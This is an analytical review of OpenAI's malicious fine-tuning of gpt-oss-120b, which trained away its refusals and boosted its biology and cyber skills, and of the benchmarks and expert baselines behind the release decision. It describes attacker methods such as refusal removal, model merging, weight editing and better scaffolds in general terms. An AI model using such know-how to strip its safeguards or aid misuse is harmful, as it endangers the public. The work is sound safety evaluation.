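OpenAI then trained one version of the model to be better at dangerous work in biology and another to be better at dangerous work in cybersecurity. It trained the biology version on web browsing and expert data on biological risk, and the cyber version on hacking exercises in a computer terminal. In both cases OpenAI used what it calls *incremental* reinforcement learning, which continues the kind of training gpt-oss had already received. It ran both the training and the tests at the model's highest reasoning setting.

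Wallace and colleagues looked for targeted gains. They did not expect a dramatic rise in general ability, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of material. They also thought incremental training was a fair imitation of an attack, because an attacker who already has gpt-oss would naturally spend money on whatever the model still lacks.

OpenAI also considered whether the paper might help attackers. The company decided the benefits of openness outweighed this risk as long as the paper described the method only in general terms, and OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned weights. That seems the right decision, but the lack of detail and weights makes the work hard for outsiders to check.

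### What OpenAI left out

The cyber experiment somewhat supports OpenAI's decision not to fine-tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, where it judged the model to be far from High. Fine-tuning barely helped in cybersecurity, and Wallace and colleagues traced most of the failures to general weaknesses in long tasks, such as bad time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too soon. Research engineering also depends on handling long tasks well, so the same weaknesses might well have limited fine-tuning there. Still, this is an inference from one domain to another, and OpenAI reported self-improvement scores only for the ordinary models.

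OpenAI also left gpt-oss-20b out of MFT because it is the less capable of the two models. The benchmark scores mostly support this choice, but the gap between the models narrows with tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the larger model scored 14.9 per cent without tools and the smaller one 10.9. With tools, they scored 19.0 and 17.3. The smaller model seems to lack knowledge more than reasoning, and a browser can supply some of that knowledge. After training in browsing, it might come closer to the larger model than the default scores suggest, though there is no reason here to expect it to overtake it. It would also be cheaper to fine-tune, which makes it the likelier choice for an attacker with little money.

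Wallace and colleagues simulated the attack on a near-final *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved shortly before training ended, rather than on the weights the public received. They say its capabilities are similar to those of the final model, but warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those in the model card. This is a minor weakness, because a difference of a point or two would matter only if the attacked model were already very close to the High threshold.

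### A floor or a ceiling?

Test scores give only a lower bound on a model's capability, because someone else may get the model to solve problems that the tester could not. A developer who wants to publish a model needs an upper bound.

A little notation makes the missing step clear. Let *S* be the score that OpenAI reached after MFT, let *T* be the score at which the model would count as High, and let *g* be the amount by which the best realistic attacker could beat OpenAI. (In reality no single score decides whether a model is High, but the logic is the same.) The argument for release needs

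*S* + *g* < *T*.

OpenAI measured *S* but not *g*, which nobody can measure directly before a release. A tester can try to make *g* small, or even negative, by attacking the model with more skill and better equipment than real attackers have, and MFT is an attempt to do this. Testing the unmodified model instead would leave *g* very large, because an attacker could gain a great deal just by removing the refusals.

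OpenAI's wording alternates between the two kinds of bound. In section 3.1 of the framework, OpenAI says that its tests should approximate the full capability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract, which is a ceiling only for that kind of adversary. In the next paragraph, it calls any single attempt at elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It promises to take this uncertainty into account but doesn't say how.

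The gpt-oss documents have the same ambiguity. In the model card, OpenAI describes its biology tests as probing the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but says that its cyber scores "likely represent lower bounds" because better elicitation could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues set out to find "the ceiling for adversarial misuse" and acknowledge that they may not have reached it.

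A post on the AI Lab Watch blog, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticised the lower-bound wording because "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". The criticism is fair, since a company that can only say a model is at least this dangerous has no grounds for clearing it. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the research institute Mila, is more pessimistic. Zhang quotes him telling Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

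Krueger is strictly right about MFT, because no experiment by one company can rule out a cleverer attack by another. But a release decision requires only a good reason to think that *g* is smaller than the distance between *S* and *T*, not a proof. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary testing. It would be more accurate to say that it gives a higher lower bound, which becomes an upper bound only if one also accepts the assumption about what attackers can do.

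### How much could OpenAI have missed?

*g* was probably small for the attacker OpenAI described. The company used the reinforcement learning system behind its own reasoning models, and it had staff who knew that system well and in-house training data that outsiders lack. Few other organisations could have matched this in the summer of 2025, and those that could were mostly AI companies with strong models of their own.

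Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways of raising the scores. In biology, they had the model answer the same multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer, which did not improve the results. In cybersecurity, they trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from an internal predecessor of o3, and they let the model propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points. The imitation experiment is the most informative, because attackers commonly try to improve a weak model by copying a stronger one. Since several different methods all added little, the model is probably close to the best performance such methods can produce.

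These checks were fairly narrow, however, and Wallace and colleagues list three ways in which they may have fallen short:

- Their training data were small and covered the relevant skills unevenly. They had plenty of cryptography puzzles, for instance, but no examples of *zero-days*, real software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.
- Their *scaffolds*, the programs that connect a model to tools and manage its work, were simple. Other researchers have had better results from systems in which one copy of a model plans and hands out tasks to others. Specialist software, or several different models working together, might also help.
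- They did no further pretraining, although many dangerous abilities depend on combining knowledge more than on reasoning.

The point about scaffolds is the most worrying, because an attacker can write a better program around the model without a cluster of GPUs, and can adopt any improvement that the open-source community publishes. An outside reviewer recommended, with high urgency, that OpenAI apply *best-of-N* scaffolding, which picks the best of several attempts, to all its tests. OpenAI declined because it had already run some scaffolding experiments and expected little further gain from repeating all the tests. Its cyber results fit that expectation, but they are weaker evidence about biology, where the failures were different.

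Attackers can also modify a model in ways other than fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists model merging (combining the weights of several models), direct editing of weights, and steering a model's internal processing while it runs, among other methods. Many of these serve mainly to defeat safeguards, which OpenAI had already done by other means. Merging, however, could in principle add skills, and Wallace and colleagues do not report trying it.

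Attackers also have the advantage of numbers. OpenAI made one serious attempt in each domain, with a deadline. After the release, thousands of people could try different data, tools and training methods, and only the best result needs to be dangerous. Most of them will do much worse than OpenAI did, and MFT is good evidence about what any one group like the attacker in the paper could achieve. It is weaker evidence about the best result anybody will ever get from the weights, which is closer to what "worst-case" in the paper's title implies.

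### Checks by others, and adoption

The best way to estimate *g* after the fact would be for an outside team to attack gpt-oss and compare its scores with OpenAI's. No team appears to have published a replication of MFT on gpt-oss, or a measurement of how much capability OpenAI failed to elicit. Replication would be difficult because OpenAI described its method only in outline, did not release the fine-tuned weights, and used some important biology questions that have never been public. Outsiders could still run a partial check on public material, such as the Cybench hacking challenges or the ProtocolQA questions on laboratory protocols. If a university group with a small budget clearly beat OpenAI's score, the claim to have simulated a worst case would be doubtful. If the group failed, that would prove very little, since OpenAI had greater resources.

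Wallace and colleagues published their paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in 2026. Conference reviewers judge whether a paper's experiments support its claims, but they don't normally rerun the experiments. Wallace and colleagues also changed the abstract slightly. In the original, they wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the conference version, they wrote that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release is "limited".

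Researchers have taken up the idea quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must analyze its potential harms under malicious fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* goes further, calling such tests "a necessary step" before any open-weight release. It also recommends that auditors get full access to the weights and that developers consider the full range of versions other people might make.

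It is less clear how far other developers have adopted such tests. Even if they run them, their figures may not be comparable with OpenAI's, because the result depends on how well the tester elicits the model's abilities.

Developers of open models also publish other kinds of safety evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Reflection's open-weight model Beam with twelve others, including gpt-oss-120b. Reflection ran each automated benchmark three times. Its testers gave the models knowledge questions and prompts from a test called BioTIER in a single turn, without tools, and classified refusals on BioTIER separately. This is a careful way to find out what a model gives someone who simply asks it a question. However, it cannot replace tests on a fine-tuned copy, because gpt-oss-120b scored zero on OpenAI's long biology questions until OpenAI trained it not to refuse.

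The resources MFT requires are one likely obstacle to its wider use. OpenAI wrote that it lacked the capacity to run MFT on every rival model in its comparison, and few developers of open models have more computing power or more specialists in biological risk than OpenAI. A smaller developer could still remove a model's refusals and test the result, which takes far fewer resources than training the model for a specific domain and would correct the worst flaw in tests of the released version. Developers also have an incentive to avoid the full procedure, because it may show that they shouldn't publish their model, while testing only the released version will usually give a more reassuring result.

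## Whether the fine-tuned model reached High in biology

OpenAI's fine-tuned model came closest to the High threshold in biology. That threshold concerns how much a model helps novices, which OpenAI could judge only through proxies. It gave the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b several sets of written questions and compared its answers with those of PhD scientists and o3. The model did well against the scientists on tests of knowledge but was worse at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI gives this weakness as the main reason the model stayed below High.

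### How OpenAI trained the biology version

OpenAI continued training gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning, giving it a web browser so that it learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading pages. OpenAI had previously found that better browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. The company also reused the training data from Deep Research, its tool for writing long reports from web sources.

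For biology, Wallace and colleagues combined public question sets with internal ones on organic chemistry and on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up from laboratory work and rarely write down. OpenAI had built the tacit-knowledge set with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that had worked with dangerous pathogens in national-security settings.

Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures. So OpenAI had o3 insert mistakes into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

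Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browser. An attacker with much less money than the one OpenAI imagined could probably get a good part of the same improvement, because removing refusals is cheap and gpt-oss comes with some training in browsing. The specialist biology data seem to have added less, though OpenAI did not measure each dataset's contribution separately.

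### The tests

OpenAI ran five biology tests of its own on gpt-oss and worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, on four more.

Of OpenAI's five tests, only the *long-form biorisk questions* are openly about weapons. They cover five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Another OpenAI model marks the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI checked its marking against a biosecurity expert's judgement. With its refusals removed, gpt-oss-120b beat the expert baseline, as did o3 and the rival open models. OpenAI had already written in the o3 system card that this test was "reaching saturation", so it is now hard to tell strong models apart by their scores on it.

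In *virology troubleshooting*, the model answers 350 unpublished multiple-choice questions from SecureBio about experiments that have gone wrong. The average human expert scores 40 per cent. Every model beat this. In earlier tests, so did GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and had never rated High.

The *tacit knowledge and troubleshooting* test is also multiple choice. Gryphon Scientific helped write the questions, which should be obscure to anyone outside the field because only people who have tried the procedure, or know someone who has, know the answer. OpenAI reports that the 80th-percentile PhD expert, who does better than four in five of the others, scores 63 per cent. The experts' *consensus*, the answer most of them chose for each question, scores 80 per cent. All the models scored above 63 per cent but no higher than 80.

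*ProtocolQA* began as a multiple-choice test published by FutureHouse, a research organisation. Each question describes a common laboratory protocol with a serious error and the bad result it produced, and asks how to fix the procedure. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an earlier critique on the LessWrong forum, noted that o1-preview, a predecessor of o3, had already matched human experts in the original format, scoring 81 per cent while experts with access to Google scored about 79. OpenAI turned 108 of the questions into short-answer ones, which are harder, and had 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience answer them. The median scientist scored 42 per cent. All the models scored lower, including the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b.

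OpenAI wrote *TroubleshootingBench* for this release, partly because ProtocolQA is built on public material that a model may have seen in training. It asked PhD scientists to write protocols that they had used and that were not available online. The scientists then introduced errors into hands-on steps, such as how to homogenise a tissue sample, and described the failed result. OpenAI kept 52 protocols, with three questions each, from more than 100 submissions. Twelve other PhD scientists answered one question per protocol, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4 per cent. No model reached it, and o3 came closest.

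The table gives the published human scores. The last column is for gpt-oss-120b after malicious fine-tuning.

| Test | Human scores | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | about 20% (experts) | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average expert) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Above the first, below the second |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 42% (median), 54% (see below) | Below both |
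| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

SecureBio's tests cover similar ground in more depth:

- The *Virology Capabilities Test* is about practical problems in virology laboratories. The full test has 322 questions, according to SecureBio, and many need images. gpt-oss can read only text, so OpenAI used 101 questions that work without pictures.
- The *Human Pathogen Capabilities Test* is about the knowledge needed to work with particular pathogens that experts selected.
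- The *Molecular Biology Capabilities Test* has 200 questions on common laboratory methods.
- *World-Class Biology* has 70 open-ended questions on matters that only a small number of scientists understand.

Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average across the four. But according to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio also tried the model on design tasks and in manual red-teaming, and found it below o3 "in overall reliability and depth".

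Wallace and colleagues found that taking the model's most common answer over many attempts did not improve its scores. Voting of this kind corrects random mistakes. If a model gives the right answer in 40 per cent of its attempts and splits the rest among several wrong ones, a large enough vote will nearly always get the question right. But if it gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, voting makes its score worse. The flat scores therefore suggest that the model's mistakes were mostly consistent ones, caused by missing knowledge or bad judgement. Extra computing would not help an attacker much with such mistakes.

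OpenAI's published biology results on repeated attempts cover only voting. Someone in a laboratory could instead try the model's suggestions one after another until something worked, so the right answer would only need to be among them.

### Which experts a model has to beat

Whether the fine-tuned model looks dangerous depends a good deal on which human score it is compared with. On the tacit knowledge test, it scored higher than at least four in five of the PhD scientists but lower than the group did by voting on each question. The first comparison alone would probably make it look like an expert. The second makes it look merely competent, but it is a very demanding comparison, because a group vote usually beats most of the group's members. The system card for OpenAI's earlier model o1 gives a third score for the same test, the median expert's 57 per cent, which even OpenAI's 2024 models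 had exceeded.

OpenAI's two documents label the higher human score on ProtocolQA differently. The model card calls 54 per cent the "consensus expert baseline", while Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile of expert accuracy. One label is probably a mistake, unless the two scores happened to coincide. A consensus is also hard to define for short written answers, and OpenAI does not explain how it would have formed one.

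The labels matter for working out which rule OpenAI was applying. If a model counts as High when it beats a typical expert on most of the tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b would be High, because it beat the expert score on long-form questions, the average on virology and (comfortably) the median on tacit knowledge. If a model has to beat the 80th percentile on every test, gpt-oss fails on TroubleshootingBench and, if the paper's label is right, on ProtocolQA. If it has to match the consensus, it fails on tacit knowledge as well. OpenAI's conclusion that the model did not reach High is compatible with the second and third rules but not with the first.

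The best evidence for OpenAI's conclusion is that the model scored below even the median scientist on ProtocolQA, the lowest of the published human baselines. TroubleshootingBench is less clear, because OpenAI published only the 80th percentile of expert scores, 36.4 per cent. The median may be lower, so a model could miss the threshold and still do better than half the experts. The samples are also small. With 52 questions, a gap of four points is about two questions, and with twelve experts, the 80th percentile depends on how the best three or four of them did.

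A more basic problem with expert baselines is that High is about what a model does for novices. A novice with a science degree would probably do far worse than the median PhD scientist at finding errors in protocols, so a model somewhat worse than the scientist could still greatly help the novice. A comparison with novices' own scores would be fairer, but OpenAI published none for these tests. It used experts as a stand-in, presumably on the assumption that a model as good as an expert could replace the expert a novice lacks. That assumption gives much more reason to worry about models that beat experts than to be relaxed about models that nearly do.

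### o3 as the yardstick

OpenAI could avoid some of these difficulties by comparing gpt-oss with a model it had already judged. SAG had decided in April 2025 that o3 was below High. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b is no more capable than o3, it must also be below High, wherever the exact threshold is.

The comparison with o3 mostly supports OpenAI's conclusion. In the model card, o3 has the highest score on virology, ProtocolQA, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on their other three main tests. They tested a near-final version of the model, which may explain why the two documents differ on tacit knowledge. The comparison also somewhat favoured gpt-oss, because OpenAI had trained it on exercises resembling ProtocolQA, whereas it had removed o3's refusals but given it no comparable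 biology training. Practice on similar questions tends to raise scores more than ability, so the fine-tuned model may be further behind o3 than its results suggest.

But o3 was itself a borderline case. When OpenAI cleared o3, it wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices", and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. METR described o3 as close to the threshold and noted that it had beaten expert baselines on all four biology tests then in use except ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought that ProtocolQA might well determine whether OpenAI called a model High, and made several recommendations about the test.

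METR's count also depends on the choice of baseline. o3 never beat the experts' consensus on tacit knowledge, so the count is three of four only with one of the lower baseline scores for that test.

Protocol debugging was thus probably the main thing that kept o3 below High, and the margin was narrow. In the o3 system card, OpenAI reported that a version of o3 with browsing and without refusals scored 43 per cent on ProtocolQA, one point above the median scientist, or about one question out of 108. By July, OpenAI had taken further steps to stop the models finding the answers online, and the score had dropped below 42. METR reports that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance. OpenAI was right to correct it, since a model that looks up the answer has not shown that it can debug a protocol. Blocking the sources does not make the test unrealistically hard either, because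 a novice could look up the same published protocol without the model's help. But the best evidence for a "below High" verdict moved by more than its margin when OpenAI changed its list of blocked websites.

OpenAI also offered o3 only as a hosted service and added safeguards against biological misuse that the framework did not require. Those safeguards would have reduced the harm if SAG had been slightly wrong about o3, but they do not apply to gpt-oss.

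### Criteria that OpenAI has not published

One of METR's most urgent requests was for clear criteria for High, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat, and why. OpenAI replied that the decision comes from "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". When METR raised the matter again after seeing the published paper, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR counted the request as only partly addressed.

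The two answers are consistent, because SAG can weigh other evidence alongside the test scores. But OpenAI has published little of this. It gives one number, the 36.4 per cent on TroubleshootingBench, and says in the model card that gpt-oss-120b "does not yet meet high indicative thresholds on complex protocol debugging tasks". The fine-tuned model beat a published expert baseline on each of the other tests, so this wording suggests that High required success at protocol debugging.

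If a model has to do well on every test to be High, OpenAI's decision to keep ProtocolQA made it harder for a model to be High, which OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention. An outside reviewer had recommended dropping the test from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused on the grounds that ProtocolQA "provided a unique safety signal" and that losing it would leave a major gap. Keeping the test would be cautious if doing well on any one test were enough to make a model High, since each extra test would then be another chance to catch a dangerous model. Without ProtocolQA, o3 would have beaten an expert baseline on every biology test OpenAI had in April. OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, as reviewers had encouraged, and no model passed it.

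A decent argument supports the stricter rule. Making a pathogen takes many steps, and a novice who cannot get past one of them fails. If novices usually get stuck on fixing failed experiments, a model that cannot help with that does not remove the obstacle, however well it answers questions about everything else. I expect most biosecurity experts would find this plausible.

But OpenAI has not made the argument in public, and the baselines that go with it seem to vary from test to test.

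Pre-registration is meant to stop a company from changing its thresholds after it has seen a score. It can do this inside OpenAI if the staff who set the thresholds and the staff who run the tests hold each other to them. It can reassure outsiders only if one of them holds a dated copy. METR suggested a practical compromise, in which a developer updates its thresholds regularly but shares them with the public or with reviewers before running any test that uses them. OpenAI would probably lose little by this, because the human scores are already public and an attacker would learn very little from finding out which of them OpenAI uses.

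### ChatGPT agent and the burden of proof

OpenAI used a lower standard of proof when it rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution on 17 July 2025. In the system card, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It argued that its earlier models had been close to the High threshold and that a series of small improvements could carry a model over it.

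Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without comprehensive mitigations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for classing the system as High without waiting for definitive evidence. OpenAI then took the same precaution, described in nearly the same words, with the reasoning model in GPT-5, which it launched two days after gpt-oss.

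On the automated tests, ChatGPT agent and the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b look much alike.

| | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | ChatGPT agent, without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the average expert | Above the average expert, no better than earlier models |
| Tacit knowledge | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% |
| ProtocolQA | Below the median expert | Below the median expert, but the highest score so far |
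| Compared with o3 | Slightly worse on most tests | Similar on knowledge, better at tasks that need research |
| OpenAI's decision | "Did not reach" High | Treated as High |

ChatGPT agent also failed to match experts at debugging protocols, the result that helped to clear gpt-oss. If that result shows that a model is below High, OpenAI should have concluded that ChatGPT agent was below High too. If OpenAI instead needs good evidence *against* High before it leaves a model without safeguards, it should have required that evidence for gpt-oss, for which safeguards were not available at all.

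OpenAI's decisions are consistent when the models are ranked by capability, although OpenAI did not explain them this way. SAG had placed o3 just below the point where precautions begin, so anything weaker needed no safeguards and anything noticeably stronger did. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b was at or slightly below o3's level, and ChatGPT agent was above it. No single test result decided either case.

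For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also had evidence beyond test scores. SecureBio found that the system was about as good as o3 at questions that rely on knowledge but better at those that require finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions of the second kind, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. They were less sure about beginners, who would still need practical skills, and warned that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI reports no similar exercise for gpt-oss, though SecureBio did red-team the model.

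The reply answers the charge of inconsistency but also shows how little room for error OpenAI had. A release is safe only if *g*, the extra capability a better attacker could find, is smaller than the model's distance from High. OpenAI's decisions put the start of its precautionary range somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT agent. If fine-tuned gpt-oss is close to o3, *g* has to be smaller than the step from o3 to ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI called incremental.

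That step came largely from better use of the web and other tools, which an attacker can improve after the release. OpenAI had already trained the fine-tuned model to browse, so its score probably reflects some of the gain. Still, OpenAI treats a hosted system as High because it cannot rule out that the system is. It might have been expected to require a wider margin for a model it could never take back, but the framework does not require one.

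### Whether the scores predict help to novices

All of this assumes that a model that does well on written questions would help a novice with lab work. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, there was very little evidence on this either way. The largest public test was then under way, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February.

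The trial ran for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The team, mostly from the research group Active Site, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, including YouTube and scientific websites, but no language models. The other could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They received goals but no instructions for five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

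This study comes unusually close to testing what the framework means by High, because the participants were novices and the control group had roughly the tools of 2021. It mainly measured whether people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Very few participants succeeded. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 did (5.2 per cent), against 5 of 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. Participants with language models did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet-only group. That difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

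Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that access to a model makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely. The signs of help were more consistent in partial progress. People with access to a model were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and they mastered cell culture about six days sooner.

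Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a smaller effect than many experts had expected. The models had enough knowledge by the standards of OpenAI's tests, but participants had trouble getting accurate answers from them, especially when choosing DNA fragments and reagents, for which the models often gave wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

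This is mostly reassuring for gpt-oss. The participants used the best hosted models of the same summer, which were probably at least as capable as the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. If those models did not make novices much more successful, gpt-oss probably wouldn't have either. The trial also suggests that written tests tend to overestimate risk, since models that beat the average virologist on paper made little difference to novices in the lab. OpenAI's own experts had predicted that beginners using ChatGPT agent would still need practical skills.

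In the model card, OpenAI counts gpt-oss's inability to read images in its favour, because this limits the model's use in a laboratory. In the trial, 60 per cent of the people with language models uploaded images for analysis, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. This exploratory result from one task gives some reason to think that the lack of vision matters less than OpenAI supposed.

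The trial cannot settle whether gpt-oss is below High, however. With only nine successes in total, it could easily have missed a real effect, and its upper estimate of 2.62 would be a large one. A person with a serious plan might work for much longer than eight weeks and have a colleague who knows the techniques. Nobody in the trial used a model that had been through OpenAI's biology training. The framework also gives no figure for "meaningful" assistance. If a novice's chance of completing the work rose from 6.6 per cent to 9 per cent, roughly a 1.4-fold increase, it would be odd to say that the model had *enabled* novices to make a virus, but the increase would still matter, particularly if many people tried.

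Language models seem to help novices more with written tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that on biosecurity-related work done at a computer, novices with language models did better than both experts and novices with only the internet. The two studies are compatible if the models help people much more with planning and answering questions than with carrying out the work. OpenAI's tests consist of questions, so they probably measure help with planning fairly well. For laboratory work, OpenAI had only proxies such as TroubleshootingBench, and nobody appears to have tested gpt-oss, fine-tuned or not, with novices in a laboratory.

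## Whether the fine-tuned model reached High in cybersecurity

OpenAI also tried to raise its own model's cybersecurity capability through fine-tuning, but the scores barely rose. A model can reach High by automating either whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, so a model below High must fall short on both. OpenAI had strong evidence that gpt-oss-120b could not run whole operations, but weaker evidence about its ability to find vulnerabilities.

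### Flags and ranges

In a *capture-the-flag* challenge (CTF), a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program, or cracks an encrypted file, to recover a secret string called the flag. The format comes from hacking competitions and suits automated testing because the test only has to check whether the player found the flag. OpenAI used over 100 public challenges, which its in-house expert sorted into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. The collegiate and professional ones take at least two linked steps, and a player cannot solve them by copying a textbook example.

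A *cyber range* is an emulated network in which the attacker has to plan and carry out a whole operation. OpenAI had five, four easy and one medium. The medium one imitates a small online shop. The model starts with access to one machine and has to get through a badly protected internal server and the shop's website to reach sensitive files in cloud storage. OpenAI notes in the o3 system card that none of these steps is new. The difficulty is that the model has to find the weaknesses and work out the right order of steps itself.

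OpenAI ran each CTF 16 times and reported *pass@12*, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. It ran the cyber ranges in three settings, giving the model only the goal, the goal plus a rough plan ("hints"), or part of the code for a solution.

### Training on 264 challenges

Wallace and colleagues trained the cyber version of gpt-oss-120b on 264 challenges, which included the high-school and collegiate sets and some that OpenAI had not graded. The model worked in a Linux terminal with common hacking tools and could also browse the web. The team used Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, to decide when to stop training, and saved the professional challenges for the final test.

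Keeping the test challenges out of fine-tuning was sensible, since the model could otherwise have scored well by remembering solutions. The challenges were public, so some solutions may still have been in gpt-oss's pretraining data. That would make the model look more capable than it was, which is a safer error than making it look less capable.

The team compared the fine-tuned model only with o3, which had also been a baseline in biology. OpenAI had judged both o3 and ChatGPT agent, its strongest released models, to be well below High in cybersecurity. The team used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7 per cent of the time. The team had no human scores, but expected a security professional to solve all the ranges and most of the CTFs.

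### The results

On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. It scored three percentage points below o3. OpenAI did not report the fine-tuned model's score on the collegiate challenges because the model had trained on them. The original gpt-oss came second to o3 on those challenges.

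The three-point gap is too small to show that o3 was better. Wallace and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each challenge and taking the 5th and 95th percentiles. They label these 95 per cent intervals, but this method normally gives 90 per cent intervals, so true 95 per cent intervals would be wider. In the o3 system card, OpenAI had also warned that resampling attempts can understate the uncertainty in small tests, because it ignores how much the problems vary in difficulty. OpenAI's description of the two models as "comparable" in the model card's summary is fair.

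It is hard to say how good either model was in absolute terms. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 59 per cent of the professional challenges within 12 attempts, and judged this insufficient for High. But Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports a CTF score of only 27 per cent in August for GPT-5, a newer and stronger model. OpenAI had probably changed the challenges or the scoring in between, so subtracting three from o3's 59 would not give a reliable score for gpt-oss.

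Every model scored 0 per cent on the ranges when given only the goal. OpenAI's two documents differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints", while the model card reports that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints". The model card fits the April results better. There were two ranges then, and o3 and o4-mini solved them only when given partial solution code. Hints got them further into the online shop, but they could not run their own code on its web server.

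The disagreement matters because a competent person can supply a rough plan. OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes bottlenecks "including by" two named routes, so other routes may also count. If one skilled planner could use the model to run dozens of intrusions, the model would remove a bottleneck even if it never worked unaided. OpenAI should have reconciled the two statements.

### Why training helped so little

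Removing refusals and training with a browser, the two changes that had helped most in biology, did little in cybersecurity. gpt-oss did not refuse requests in the cyber tests. Even after the browser training, the model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4 per cent.

The browsing result may understate what an attacker could get from the web. To stop the model from looking up answers, OpenAI had o3 list every domain that carried solutions or source code for the challenges, then blocked them. Several competitions publish this material on GitHub, which also hosts a lot of public attack software. OpenAI didn't publish its list, but if it blocked all of GitHub, the model lost a resource that real attackers use.

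Most of the model's failures came from handling long tasks poorly. For example, it misunderstood the time limits on its tools and ignored useful hints. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that further training on hacking exercises changed little, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on long tasks.

That explanation is plausible, but a better program around the model could probably fix some of these faults, for example by enforcing time limits, repairing malformed commands and recording what the model has tried. Attackers would not need any knowledge of hacking to write one. Such weaknesses also did not last long in OpenAI's own models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent on CTFs in November 2025, three months after GPT-5 scored 27 per cent. OpenAI achieved this with a new model and far more resources than the attacker it had imagined,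 so the jump doesn't show that anyone could do the same with gpt-oss.

OpenAI also tried to raise the scores with imitation training and by letting the model choose among several next steps, but each method added at most four points. For the imitation training, OpenAI also tried having gpt-oss first reword the example solutions in a style closer to its own, but this did not help. Wallace and colleagues add that none of these methods would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. This seems inconsistent with the model card, where the fine-tuned model is only three points behind o3. The team tested a slightly earlier version of the model, which may explain the difference. They don't report combining these methods with the full fine-tuning, which could have matched or passed o3 if the gains had added up.

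### Trying again until it works

An attacker can also simply run the model many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far this would go by fitting a curve to the fine-tuned model's scores:

pass@*k* = 100 · (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

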